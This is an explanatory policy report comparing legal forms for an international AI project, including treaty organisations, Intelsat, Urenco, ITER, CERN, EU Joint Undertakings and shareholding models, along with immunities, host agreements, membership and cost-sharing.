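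Later treaties extended the arrangement to other countries. An agreement signed in Washington in 1992, which the Dutch nuclear archive Laka Foundation reproduces in part, covers an enrichment plant in the United States. France joined the collaboration on centrifuges under the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005. Research and manufacture moved to a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, owned equally by Urenco and the French group Areva, according to a later agreement published by the UK Government. The French could therefore use the centrifuge without buying into Urenco, and the original governments kept their say over where the technology went.

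In an AI version, three or four allied governments might charter a company, or agree on an existing one, and leave product development and sales to its board. Their committee would decide who could hold the weights, which countries could host data centres and what security clearance staff needed. An AI company can sell answers from a model without handing over the weights, just as Urenco sells enriched uranium without sharing its centrifuge designs. The committee's unanimity rule protects every member but would be a burden if each new model needed approval, so the governments could approve general conditions in advance and keep the veto for transfers of weights. The form would be hard to extend to rivals, since a hostile member could block any decision and would learn the secrets the treaty exists to protect.

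### A partnership with no new organisation

Under the 1998 Space Station agreement, each partner pays for its own share of the work, subject to its own budget procedures. The space agencies manage the programme through joint boards that aim for consensus, with NASA in the lead role. The partners promised not to sue one another for most damage.

The first module of the International Space Station went into orbit in November 1998, ten months after the partners signed the agreement and more than two years before it entered into force in March 2001. Years of planning under the 1988 agreement had made this speed possible, so a new AI partnership should not count on the same pace.

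A partnership suits contributions that stay separate. Japan's laboratory on the International Space Station, for example, still has its own owner and a government responsible for it. A joint training run combines every partner's data, code and computing time into one set of model weights, and nobody can separate out one partner's contribution afterwards. Without an organisation to own the model, the partners would have to choose one partner as owner or own it jointly. They would also have no shared employer for the engineers. A partnership would work better for governments that keep their own AI projects and want to test one another's models, share research or agree on what to do in an emergency.

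### Forms under European Union law

European governments can create a body without writing a new treaty, because Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already allows the EU to set up Joint Undertakings to carry out its research and technology programmes. The European Commission proposes each Joint Undertaking, and the Council of national ministers adopts the regulation that creates it. The regulation also sets the membership of the governing board, which can include governments, the Commission and companies.

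Under a 2009 EU regulation, several countries can instead use a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a common legal entity for running a research facility. Governments apply to the Commission, which creates the consortium by decision. The facility must operate mainly on a non-economic basis. The form could suit a computing centre for academic researchers, but a developer that wanted to license its models to businesses would soon reach the limits on commercial work.

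*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for a Joint Undertaking. The Centre wants a body that can pay competitive salaries, take public and private money, sell what it develops and admit countries outside the EU, while governments keep control. It estimates that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion, mostly for data centres. At the Centre's request, the non-profit The Good Lobby compared six legal models, including CERN, a research infrastructure consortium and EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers. It found that a Joint Undertaking fit best, provided the founders adapted its rules. The Centre rejects a treaty organisation mainly because it would take too long to set up, and points out that EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed.

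A fast legal start does not help much if the body then cannot hire, and EuroHPC has struggled to find staff. In 2023 it recruited only 21 more people, bringing its total to 36. The Centre partly blames restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC imposed on itself, and says an AI body should not copy them. EuroHPC cited a lack of administrative staff and the difficulty of finding rare specialists, who would be even harder to find in AI.

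A Joint Undertaking would also give countries outside the EU a weaker position than the Centre would like, because EU institutions set its rules. The Centre wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founding members, and in a treaty negotiation they would help write the founding text. Britain takes part in EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, through its association with EU research programmes.

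Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, want a treaty, which the Centre would avoid. They argue that CERN succeeded because it was independent of companies, single governments and bodies such as the Commission, and because it took only public money. A Joint Undertaking with the Commission and private partners on its board would not meet those conditions. They also argue that the treaty let CERN plan over decades. But they are generalizing from one very successful laboratory whose field had no commercial competitors, which does not show that a treaty body would keep up with AI companies. Besides speed, the two sides also disagree about industry's role. The Centre thinks an AI body needs industry inside it to turn research into products, while Hoos and Irgens think industry's presence would distort the research.

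Hoos and Irgens think the Commission's own programmes follow neither plan. After Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea of a "CERN for AI" in February 2025, the Commission presented its AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers across Europe, and AI for Science, which Hoos and Irgens describe as largely a bundle of research grants. They argue that neither programme resembles CERN. The Commission also announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a step towards a European AI research council. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* urged the Commission to make RAISE independent, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking, and to give it a central laboratory as well as funding for projects elsewhere.

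### Shares in AI companies instead of a treaty body

Bostrom's alternative would leave AI development with companies and open their ownership to the world. The model works with one leading company or several. In Bostrom's example of a single American company, people and governments everywhere could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and the company could reserve these high-vote shares for its founders or for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. The host government would regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a dangerous model. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell.

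A company is an attractive legal form because most of what it needs already exists. Companies know how to issue shares, courts know how to protect them, and private investors could supply money that governments would otherwise have to find. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), which compares Bostrom's model with the alternatives, estimates that his model would take months to set up, compared with years for a body like CERN or Intelsat.

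Bostrom also argues that American property law may protect foreigners better than an American treaty would. Britain worked with the United States on the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised full cooperation after the war, but Congress ended this cooperation in 1946. In American courts, a later statute overrides even a Senate-approved treaty. The Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. But the wartime agreements were not ratified treaties, and a government that joined an AI project for access to the models, or for a say in their use, would not regain either by winning compensation. Bostrom acknowledges that American law also allows the government to freeze foreign assets in a crisis, and suggests further safeguards, such as data centres abroad or a group of countries that could jointly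 switch off the company's computers.

Selling shares in an AI company to foreign investors would not bind their governments, however. If a Chinese sovereign wealth fund owned a fifth of an American AI company, China could still train its own models, and the American government could still restrict what the company sold abroad, however the foreign shareholders voted. Bostrom concedes that rivals would probably continue their own projects, and hopes only that a stake in the profits would make them hurry less. He also notes that a treaty organisation does not stop competitors by itself, as Intelsat's history shows, and that states could add agreements to his model later. Such agreements are central for MacAskill in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, because he thinks most of the benefit of an international project comes from a monopoly on developing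 AGI, together with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A company could gain a monopoly in practice by outcompeting or buying its rivals, but only governments can agree with one another to prevent new projects from starting.

According to Algon, Wei Dai, a commentator on AI risk, objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for having made AI more dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, within limits, but should not retroactively punish people for investing under the existing rules.

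### Which form for which purpose

A body's exclusive right to develop AGI depends on what states promise, and they could make that promise under any legal form based on a treaty between them. The table therefore has no separate row for such a body.

| Purpose | Form that suits it best | Pace of the precedent | Main drawback for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research, or safety research that members will publish | International organisation | CERN: more than two and a half years from planning council to entry into force | Slow to set up, with no built-in place for companies |
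| A frontier developer that allied governments and companies finance together | Intelsat's two layers | First satellite within a year of the interim agreement; four years to agree permanent terms and bring them into force | Each state designates a single company |
| Commercial development of secret technology by a few close allies | Company under a supervising treaty | Urenco: almost eighteen months from signature to incorporation | Any member can block a decision, and employees can still leak |
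| Cooperation between national AI projects, such as joint testing | Partnership without an organisation | Space Station: first module ten months after signature, following years of planning | No common owner for a jointly trained model |
| A European developer with public and private money | Joint Undertaking | EuroHPC: ten months from proposal to operation | Countries outside the EU join on the EU's terms |
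| Shared computing for European researchers | European Research Infrastructure Consortium | Needs a Commission decision, but no new treaty | Little room for commercial work |
| Wider sharing of profits, with some influence for investors | Shares in AI companies | Months, on Algon's estimate | States remain free to run rival projects |

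## Giving the body legal personality, immunities and a host agreement

A company gets legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name, by registering under a country's law. An international organisation has no equivalent register, so its founders write legal personality into the treaty. Without it, an AI body could not buy chips or sue someone who stole its model. Founders usually add immunities as well. States could grant these to a physics laboratory without much worry, but they are harder to justify for an AI developer, whose mistakes could hurt many people who never dealt with it.

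### The words of a personality clause

Article IV of the 1971 Intelsat agreement gives Intelsat "juridical personality", or legal personality. It also gives Intelsat the full capacity "necessary for the exercise of its functions and the achievement of its ...", so the organisation's capacity depends partly on its purpose clause. The article then gives four examples of this capacity, introduced by "including", so the list is not exhaustive.

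- Intelsat can conclude agreements with states and other international organisations. These are treaties, and the headquarters agreement is usually among the first.
- It can contract, as any business does. An AI body would use this power to buy chips and electricity and to hire engineers.
- It can acquire and dispose of property. Article I defines property as anything "to which a right of ownership can attach", plus contractual rights. That works for a satellite, but legal systems differ on whether anyone can own a data file as such, so an AI treaty should name model weights and training data expressly.
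- It can be a party to legal proceedings, as claimant or defendant. Whether a court may actually hear a claim against it depends on its immunity.

The second half of Article IV requires each member to do whatever is needed to make these powers effective in its own law. Otherwise a court in a country such as Britain, where courts need a statute to apply a treaty, might treat the organisation as if it did not exist.

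Article 5 of the ITER agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, grants international legal personality and domestic legal capacity in separate paragraphs, whereas Intelsat's clause combines them. International legal personality lets ITER make agreements with states and other organisations. Domestic legal capacity covers contracts, property and lawsuits in each member's territory. It also includes the power to obtain licences, because ITER needs French permits for its reactor. An AI body would want the same power if a host state began to license data centres or large training runs.

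CERN's Article IX provides much less. It gives CERN legal personality in its members' metropolitan territories (their home territory, excluding colonies) and does not mention international personality. CERN has still made treaties with its host states for decades. An AI treaty could take the two paragraphs of ITER's Article 5 and add a duty to legislate, which Intelsat's agreement has and Article 5 lacks.

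### Personality towards states that have not joined

None of these clauses binds a non-member. The leading authority on that problem is *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, an advisory opinion the International Court of Justice gave in April 1949. Zionist militants had killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator, in Jerusalem in September 1948, and the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from the state responsible. Israel had not yet joined the UN.

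The UN Charter did not expressly give the organisation international personality. The Court inferred it from the tasks and organs that members had given the UN, which could not do its work unless it could hold rights of its own. The judges held unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the harm to the victim. They also held that it could claim against a non-member. Fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an entity with "objective international personality", which existed for non-members as well as members.

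Ten states that founded an AI body could not rely on that argument, because it depends on a large number of founding states. Many lawyers now think that any properly founded organisation is a legal person for all states, but the 1949 opinion is narrower. A non-member state can settle the question for itself by signing an agreement with the organisation.

National courts sometimes recognise an international organisation as a legal person even when their own state is not a member. In *Arab Monetary Fund v Hashim* (1991), the House of Lords let the fund, an organisation of Arab states, sue its former director in England. Britain was not a member, but the fund's host, the United Arab Emirates, had given it legal personality under Emirati law, and English courts recognise foreign legal persons. A similar law in an AI body's host state would therefore help the body sue abroad over stolen money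 or model weights. It would only help the body bring claims, because a non-member that recognises it as a legal person does not thereby promise it immunity.

### What the immunities cover

The ITER founding treaty gives the organisation, its staff and the members' representatives the immunities "necessary for the exercise of their functions". A separate agreement sets out the details, and its final draft appears in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006).

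Under that text, ITER has immunity from jurisdiction, so a national court may not hear a claim against it. It also has immunity from execution, so a court may not enforce a judgment by seizing its bank account or equipment. There are four exceptions. ITER can expressly waive its immunity in a particular case. People can sue over accidents involving its vehicles. Courts can enforce arbitration awards made under its written contracts, and they can attach a staff member's salary to pay a debt. Governments may not requisition, confiscate or expropriate ITER's property, "wherever situated".

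ITER's buildings, archives and documents are "inviolable". Officials need the organisation's consent to enter the site or read its files.

Staff are immune for what they do, say or write in their official work, even after they leave. The immunity does not cover traffic offences. The director-general also has the privileges of a diplomat. A member state may deny its own nationals some benefits, such as exemption from military service, but not the immunity for official acts. At an AI body, that immunity would stop a government from prosecuting one of its own citizens for following the director-general's order to withhold the model weights from that government. An engineer who sold the weights would not be protected, since selling them is not official work.

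Intelsat's founders settled less in advance. Article XV exempted the organisation from income tax, direct property tax and customs duties on satellites, and promised staff immunity for official acts. It left the extent of that immunity and everything else to a headquarters agreement with the United States and a protocol among the other members. An AI body that expects to hold valuable model weights soon after it opens should protect them in its founding treaty rather than wait for later agreements.

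An essay from the British think tank Chatham House on a "CERN for AI" argues that such protections, together with direct government funding, give CERN more insulation from political pressure than even national laboratories have.

An organisation can also waive its immunity. ITER's treaty requires a waiver when immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's interests. For the organisation and its staff, however, the council must decide unanimously whether those conditions are met, so one member could keep a director out of court against the wishes of the other six. An AI treaty could let a majority of the council decide, or give the decision to an independent panel that must publish its reasons.

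### Whether "archives" would include model weights

The article of ITER's immunities agreement that protects "archives and documents" does not define them. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations lists papers, films, tapes, registers, ciphers and codes among a consulate's archives, which suggests that the medium does not matter. An AI body's emails, test reports and training logs would qualify, and a stored set of training data probably would too.

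It is harder to decide whether model weights count as archives. They resemble a document because they are a file that records the result of training. But they are also the working part of a machine that the organisation runs, perhaps for paying customers, and operating equipment such as a particle accelerator is not an archive. A court might well protect a backup copy of the weights but hesitate to protect a copy in use by customers.

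The rules on property are only a partial fallback. Requisition, confiscation and expropriation all involve taking something from its owner, but police who copied the weights would leave the original in place. A drafter should therefore define archives to include weights and training data in any form, and forbid officials to access them, copy them or compel anyone to disclose them.

Renting servers weakens the body's legal protection. Suppose the body has its seat in one member state and runs a copy of its model in a cloud company's data centre in another. The company owns the data hall, so the hall may not count as the body's premises. The company also holds the disks. The UN's 1946 convention on its own immunities addressed this by protecting documents "belonging to it or held by it" wherever they are, and property "by whomsoever held". ITER's text includes "wherever situated" but lacks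 the words about who holds the property, which an AI treaty should restore.

Even that wording would not bind a non-member, and the cloud company may be based in one. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls on servers abroad. If the United States had not granted the body immunity, the company could face an American order that the host state's treaty forbids. The body could encrypt its stored copies of the weights and keep the keys. Encryption gives less protection to a copy in use, because chips without special protective hardware have to work on decrypted weights.

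Estonia faced a version of this problem when it wanted backups of its government databases outside the country. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg that made its space in a data centre there inviolable, instead of relying on the existing rules for embassies. An AI body could make the same kind of agreement with every state where it keeps a copy.

Giving members copies of the model weights would undo much of this. In the 1980s, creditors of the International Tin Council, a failed price-support organisation based in London, wanted to use its documents in court. The House of Lords held that documents the council had passed with authority to outsiders, including its own member states, were no longer part of its archives. By the same reasoning, a government that received the weights from an AI body would hold its own copy, which the body's immunity would not cover.

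### ITER's immunities in the United States

Six of ITER's seven parties, all but the United States, concluded the separate immunities agreement. The preamble of the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) names the six, and the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities* (2006) dates the text to 21 November 2006, the day the parties signed the founding treaty. Four days earlier, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006) dealt with applying both agreements provisionally.

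The United States still had the same general duty under the founding treaty. In a joint declaration, the parties recorded that it would meet this duty through its International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. An organisation qualifies under that act if the United States takes part in it under a treaty or an act of Congress and the President designates it by executive order (U.S. Code, *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations*). *Executive Order 13451* (Bush, 2007) designated ITER on 19 November 2007, citing the Energy Policy Act of 2005 as the act of Congress authorising U.S. participation.

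The U.S. Department of Energy's *President Bush Issues Executive Order Designating ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007) announced that the order fulfilled American commitments and gave ITER "limited" immunities. It came about a week before the ITER council's first meeting.

A president can grant this status quickly by executive order. *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (Trump, 2026) did so as recently as January 2026 for the Board of Peace, a body set up in connection with the reconstruction of Gaza. But the statute also lets a president limit or withdraw an organisation's immunities by another order. If a president did that to an AI body, the United States might be in breach of the treaty, yet American courts would probably follow the order.

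### Two cases that limit immunity

The 1945 statute gives designated organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments, which was almost complete when the statute was passed. The United States has since allowed suits against foreign governments over their commercial activities, and in *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019) the Supreme Court had to decide whether that change also applied to organisations.

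The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishers sued the IFC in Washington, where it is headquartered, and blamed the plant for polluting their land and water. The US Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to one. US law gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments, and the Court read this to mean the immunity those governments have at the time of the suit. It added that an organisation's founding treaty could set a different level of immunity.

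The villagers still lost, because lower courts later found that their claim was essentially about conduct in India, and the exception for commercial activity requires a close enough link to the United States. An AI body that sold access to its model from an American data centre would find it much harder to use that defence. If its immunity rested on the 1945 statute alone, customers could sue it over a bad contract in the United States, while courts in other member states would have to dismiss their claims. Founders who want the same rule in every member state have to write it into the treaty, and the United States has to accept that provision.

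European courts have looked at how immunity affects the claimant. A British company placed two programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. When the work ended in 1990, they sued in a German labour court, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them employees of the agency. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts accepted the claim.

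In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that the European Space Agency's immunity from suit in German courts did not violate two contract workers' right to a court. The Court held that a "material factor" was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. They could have gone to the agency's own appeals board or sought damages from the firms that had hired them out.

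The judgment did not make immunity depend on another remedy in every case. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had nowhere else to bring a claim against the UN. Some national courts have been stricter. In 2009 Belgium's highest court refused to uphold the Western European Union's immunity against a former employee because it found the organisation's internal appeals system inadequate. An AI body with inadequate internal remedies could therefore lose its immunity in some member states but not others.

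Staff of international organisations usually take employment disputes to an administrative tribunal. The UN has two, which Secretariat staff can use to contest administrative decisions, according to a page from the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA, 2025). A smaller organisation can send its cases to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, as CERN does. Contractors usually rely on arbitration clauses. People in Waite and Kennedy's position, who work on the site but have a contract with someone else, can be left without either option. AI developers also use contract workers, so the treaty should open the staff tribunal to everyone who works under the organisation's direction.

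### The International Law Commission's draft guidelines

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, has been working on disputes like these since 2022. Reinisch's *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (2025) records that several governments feared immunity could lead to a denial of justice. Malaysia, for example, accepted that organisations need immunity to function but said they must not use it to obstruct access to justice.

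On 29 May 2026 the Commission adopted twelve draft guidelines on first reading, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), and it approved the commentaries on 23 July. The International Law Commission's *Recent Developments* (2026) dates the final version of its annual report to 14 September. The UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal matters, then considered the Commission's work at meetings from 26 to 28 October, as listed in the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The guidelines still need a second reading, and even the final version will be a set of recommendations.

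Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, explains that some experts wanted to write that states "shall" respect immunity and others preferred "should", so they compromised on "is to be respected". The later guidelines address organisations, which should try to resolve disputes with private parties despite their immunity and must provide "appropriate modes" of settlement. Private parties should have wider access to a court or to "reasonable alternative means" (the phrase from *Waite and Kennedy*), which may include arbitration and administrative tribunals. The procedure must be effective and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice. Fife adds that the committee did not mean to oblige organisations to waive their immunity.

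Founders of an AI body can copy the guidelines on remedies into the treaty without waiting for the second reading. The guidelines would then bind the organisation.

### Would immunity shield a dangerous developer?

A company that released a dangerous model could face lawsuits, orders to disclose internal documents, and in some countries a police search. An AI body with ITER's immunities could claim immunity from all three. Its archives would be closed to the people it had harmed, and any council member could veto a waiver of immunity. An employee who warned the public might have no independent court to turn to. Founders could come to value the legal form because it kept the riskiest work out of the courts' reach.

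In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera into Haiti, and about 10,000 people died. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations required the UN to provide appropriate modes of settling private claims, but in 2013 the UN rejected the victims' claims as "not receivable", and US courts then upheld its immunity. A treaty duty to provide some remedy is therefore not enough to protect people the organisation harms if it decides for itself which claims it will hear.

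Removing immunity altogether would let the host government seize the servers through its own courts and take the model from the other members, or threaten to. The protections against seizure and search matter most for preventing this, and the founders can keep them while giving up much of the immunity from suit.

The World Bank's founding articles let outsiders sue the bank in member states where it has an office or has issued securities, but they bar suits by member states and protect its property from seizure until a final judgment. An AI body could accept suits over its sales on the same terms, except that even a final judgment could not be enforced against its model weights, so creditors could collect only from its funds.

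Arbitration is the simplest remedy for suppliers and customers. ITER's draft agreement permits arbitration clauses in written contracts and lets courts enforce the awards. An AI treaty could require such clauses. But they would not help those without a contract, such as a hospital that loses its records to a hacker who used the body's model.

Injured people would need a standing claims tribunal. The treaty would have to create it at the outset, let them apply to it directly, keep the council from choosing its judges case by case, and make its awards binding. The tribunal would also need access to internal records, with closed hearings for anything that would help someone steal or misuse the model. How much the body should pay and who should provide the money depend on the treaty's liability rules.

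A treaty can grant a body immunity from courts and still bind it to safety rules. Under ITER's treaty, the organization's immunities do not reduce its duty to obey French law on nuclear safety and related matters. An AI treaty could go further and give named safety inspectors a right to enter without a waiver of immunity.

### Terms for host agreements in several states

ITER's field team agreements are a precedent for a body that has to sign many host agreements. An AI body should use one standard text for all of them, because anyone trying to obtain the model weights needs only the least protected copy. The standard text could include the following terms.

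- Premises: the agreement identifies every building, or every locked section of a rented data hall, that counts as the body's premises. Officials enter only with consent, which the body gives in advance for fires and similar emergencies. The owner of a rented hall signs a matching contract.
- Weights and data: the host treats every copy as part of the body's archives, whether it is on a disk or running on a chip. It may not demand a copy from the body's contractors either.
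- Power and cooling: at ITER, the host side undertook to provide a grid connection for up to 500 megawatts in pulses and 120 megawatts continuously, plus water to carry away an average of 450 megawatts of heat. A host for AI data centres could make similar promises and agree never to cut power or network links to put pressure on the body.
- Emergency shutdown: the agreement names the officials who can ask for a model to be switched off, the evidence they must give and the time in which the director has to respond.
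- Security: the host guards the outside of the site and the body controls the inside. They agree on how to vet staff, and the host may not use vetting to exclude one member's nationals.
- Entry and visas: the host admits staff, council members and inspectors from every member state within a fixed time. Intelsat's treaty required hosts of its meetings to admit all representatives entitled to attend.
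- Taxes and imports: the host exempts the body from direct taxes and lets in chips and other equipment free of duty, subject to the export rules that the founders accept.
- Staff: immunity covers official acts only, and the agreement states that taking or disclosing weights without permission is never an official act.
- Local claims: landlords, suppliers and neighbours can take the body to arbitration or to the claims tribunal in the host state, in the local language.
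- Disputes between the body and the host: either side can insist on binding arbitration. Intelsat's treaty made arbitration compulsory for legal disputes between the organisation and its members, whereas ITER's parties must try consultation and can request mediation, but go to arbitration only if both sides agree.
- Closure: Intelsat's headquarters agreement was independent of the founding treaty and had its own rules on termination. If a host ends its agreement with an AI body, all the protections should continue until the body has moved or erased every copy of the weights on the site.

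## Setting membership, contributions and votes

An AI body's immunities and host agreements bind only the states that accept them, so its treaty also has to settle who may join, what each member pays and how many votes it gets. Negotiators tend to bargain over these terms together, because a government that pays half the costs will not accept one vote in thirty, and small contributors will hesitate to join a body that one member can control alone.

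### Who may join

A state that wants to join CERN applies to the president of the council, and every existing member has to agree before the state can join. Most applicants now spend some years as associate members first. Slovenia, for example, became an associate in 2017 and a full member in 2025. The council opened membership to states outside Europe in 2010, and Israel joined in 2014.

ITER began as a closed group of seven. Under its agreement, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, any other state or international organisation may accede only if the council agrees unanimously. The applicant gives at least six months' notice, and the council sets the conditions. Twenty years after the signing, ITER still has the same seven members. It lists narrower technical cooperation agreements with three non-members, Australia, Kazakhstan and Canada.

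European countries belong to ITER only through Euratom, and two have lost their places as a result. Britain dropped out when it left Euratom after Brexit. ITER honours its existing contracts with British companies but does not sign new ones. Switzerland lost its place after 2020 and regained it on 1 January 2026 by joining Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's share. If the European Union joined an AI body as a single member, the treaty should state what happens to a country that leaves the EU, especially if that country hosts a data centre.

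Intelsat's 1964 agreement, published by the UK Foreign Office, named nineteen prospective members and opened membership to any member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. For the first six months, Intelsat's committee had to approve a newcomer's share. After that, any ITU member could accede on financial terms that the committee set, and the committee had no express power to reject a state. Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen all acceded before the end of 1965.

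This method spares the founders from judging each applicant, but they inherit the other organisation's disputes over membership. The government in Taiwan held China's seat at the ITU in 1964 and signed the Intelsat agreement. The ITU gave the seat to Beijing in 1972, and the People's Republic joined Intelsat in 1977. An AI treaty open to "members of the United Nations" would shut out Taiwan, home of TSMC, whose chips Forethought describes as irreplaceable for now. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting "separate customs territories" as well as states. China joined in December 2001 and Taiwan a few weeks later. The same wording might work again, though China cares much more about chips than it did about tariffs.

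### What an associate member gets

Associate membership offers fewer rights at a lower cost to states that cannot or do not want to join fully. At CERN an associate pays at least a tenth of what it would owe as a full member, with a minimum of one million Swiss francs a year. Its delegates can attend the council's open sessions but cannot vote. Its citizens can apply for fellowships and fixed-term jobs, and its companies can bid for contracts up to a limit linked to its contribution. A state on its way to full membership starts at a higher rate and pays more each year. India and Pakistan are both associates, which shows that the status can suit rival states.

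CERN publishes its results, so its associates pay to take part in the work. An AI body would keep its best models private, so its associates would mostly pay for access. Forethought suggests a small group of founders with full access to the technology and a larger group with limited access. The associates might use the model at members' prices, send researchers to work on safety and bid for contracts, but they would not receive the weights or vote on when to release a new model.

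Most governments may want only cheap answers from the model, so the founders would have to reserve something valuable for full members, or few states would pay the full contribution. The obvious candidates are votes, a share of the profits and first call on computing time when it is scarce. The treaty should also guarantee associates a period of notice before the body cuts their access, because a country that has built its tax office or hospitals around the model could otherwise lose it without warning, and could not outvote the members who made that decision.

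### Three ways to divide the bill

CERN's council sets each member's percentage contribution based on its average net national income over three years, and it can cap a member's share or allow for special circumstances. Germany pays about a fifth of the total and Britain roughly a sixth. In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece had to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying its CERN fees. CERN temporarily suspended the fees and kept Greece as a member, according to *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), published by the legal website Lawfare.

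Curl would rather link payments to benefits. Italians make up 16.1 per cent of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent, so under a scale based on researcher numbers, Italy would pay more than Germany, although Germany has the larger economy. But members could then cut their bills by sending fewer people. National income is a cruder measure, but a government cannot easily manipulate it to reduce its contribution.

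ITER's founders divided the construction cost into eleven equal parts. Europe took five, or about 45 per cent, and the other six members took one each, or about 9 per cent. France, as host, pays a fifth of Europe's part. Once the reactor is running, Europe will pay 34 per cent, the United States and Japan 13 per cent each, and China, India, Russia and South Korea 10 per cent each. Europe's share is larger during construction partly because it has the site and the jobs that come with it. By ITER's own account, members provide nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money.

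Intelsat's interim agreement gave each signatory a quota, which set both its votes and its percentage of an estimated $200 million in costs. The American signatory, with 61.0 per cent, owed $122 million, Britain's owed $16.8 million and the Vatican's owed $100,000. If costs exceeded the estimate, signatories could decline to contribute more. Others could then cover the unpaid part and gain quota, but a total above $300 million required a special conference. From 1973, each signatory's investment share was based on its actual percentage of all use of the satellites, subject to a small minimum.

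Intelsat also repaid its investors. Every user paid a charge for satellite capacity, which covered running costs, the gradual repayment of capital and a return on it. The repayments and return went to the signatories in proportion to their shares. A signatory with 10 per cent of the use put in 10 per cent of the capital, paid 10 per cent of the charges and received 10 per cent of the repayments and return, so it ended up paying little more than the cost of its own use. A signatory that used less than its share made money from the others.

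An AI body could charge for computing time in the same way, but the first shares would have to rest on a forecast, as Intelsat's did, because a model has no users until the body has paid to train it. Members could also inflate their use to gain votes. Intelsat's 1971 agreement, in the United Nations text, guarded against some of this by counting only international traffic and a few similar services towards votes, so a country could not gain votes through ordinary domestic calls. AI has no clear equivalent of international traffic, because a bank in Frankfurt may use the model through an American software company, and either country could claim that use. Safety research would need a separate levy, since no customer orders it.

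### What in-kind supply did to ITER

Governments like to contribute components to ITER because the money stays at home and their companies learn to build fusion reactors. Each member has a domestic agency, with its own staff and budget, that orders parts from the member's own industry. The member gets credit for the agreed value of each part, regardless of what the part cost to make.

During ITER's design phase, its planners warned that the total cost would depend greatly on how the participants divided up the components and how each one ran its procurement. The United States soon found that its own prices were far above the agreed values. *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005) reports that the American share was $513 million by the project's figures. The US Department of Energy then used estimates obtained partly from American industry, added a project office and arrived at $792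 million. A contingency reserve raised this to $924 million, before inflation.

Europe's costs rose further. In 2001 planners expected ITER to cost about €5.9 billion in total, with Europe paying €2.7 billion. By 2010 the limit on Europe's share alone was €6.6 billion, according to Research Professional News' *Iter to cost Europe €10bn* (2017). In 2016 an independent review confirmed that the first stage needed another €4.6 billion and could not start before December 2025, five years after the previous target, according to *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* (Kramer, 2016).

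ITER missed that date too. In 2024 it announced a new plan that needed about €5 billion more. According to the announcement, as quoted by SoylentNews, ITER's costs have been hard to estimate because members supply most contributions as components and often do not have to publish what they spent. Auditors put the extra cost to the European Union alone at €4.2 billion, Nuclear Engineering International reports. If Europe pays 45 per cent, the total extra cost would be more than €9 billion. The two estimates of the total probably cover different costs, but outsiders are unlikely to be able to reconcile them.

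In-kind supply was one of several causes. ITER's annual report for 2023 cites the pandemic, delays in making first-of-a-kind components, trouble assembling them, and defects in the vacuum vessel and cooling pipes. A central buyer with cash would have faced most of these problems too. No second ITER was built with pooled money, so the effect of in-kind supply can't be isolated by direct comparison.

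Still, in-kind supply made the delays harder to contain, because work on one machine had to wait for factories that answered to different governments. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, has nine sectors that must fit together precisely. South Korea made four and Europe five. The last sector reached the site in October 2026 after sixteen years in the making, according to *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. Research is now due to begin in 2034, and use of the full fusion fuel in 2039.

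ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), reports that the project has kept to its schedule and costs better than ever before under the 2024 plan. He is assessing his own project, but 24 Канал also reports that a crew installed the sixth section of the reactor core in July 2026, almost six months early.

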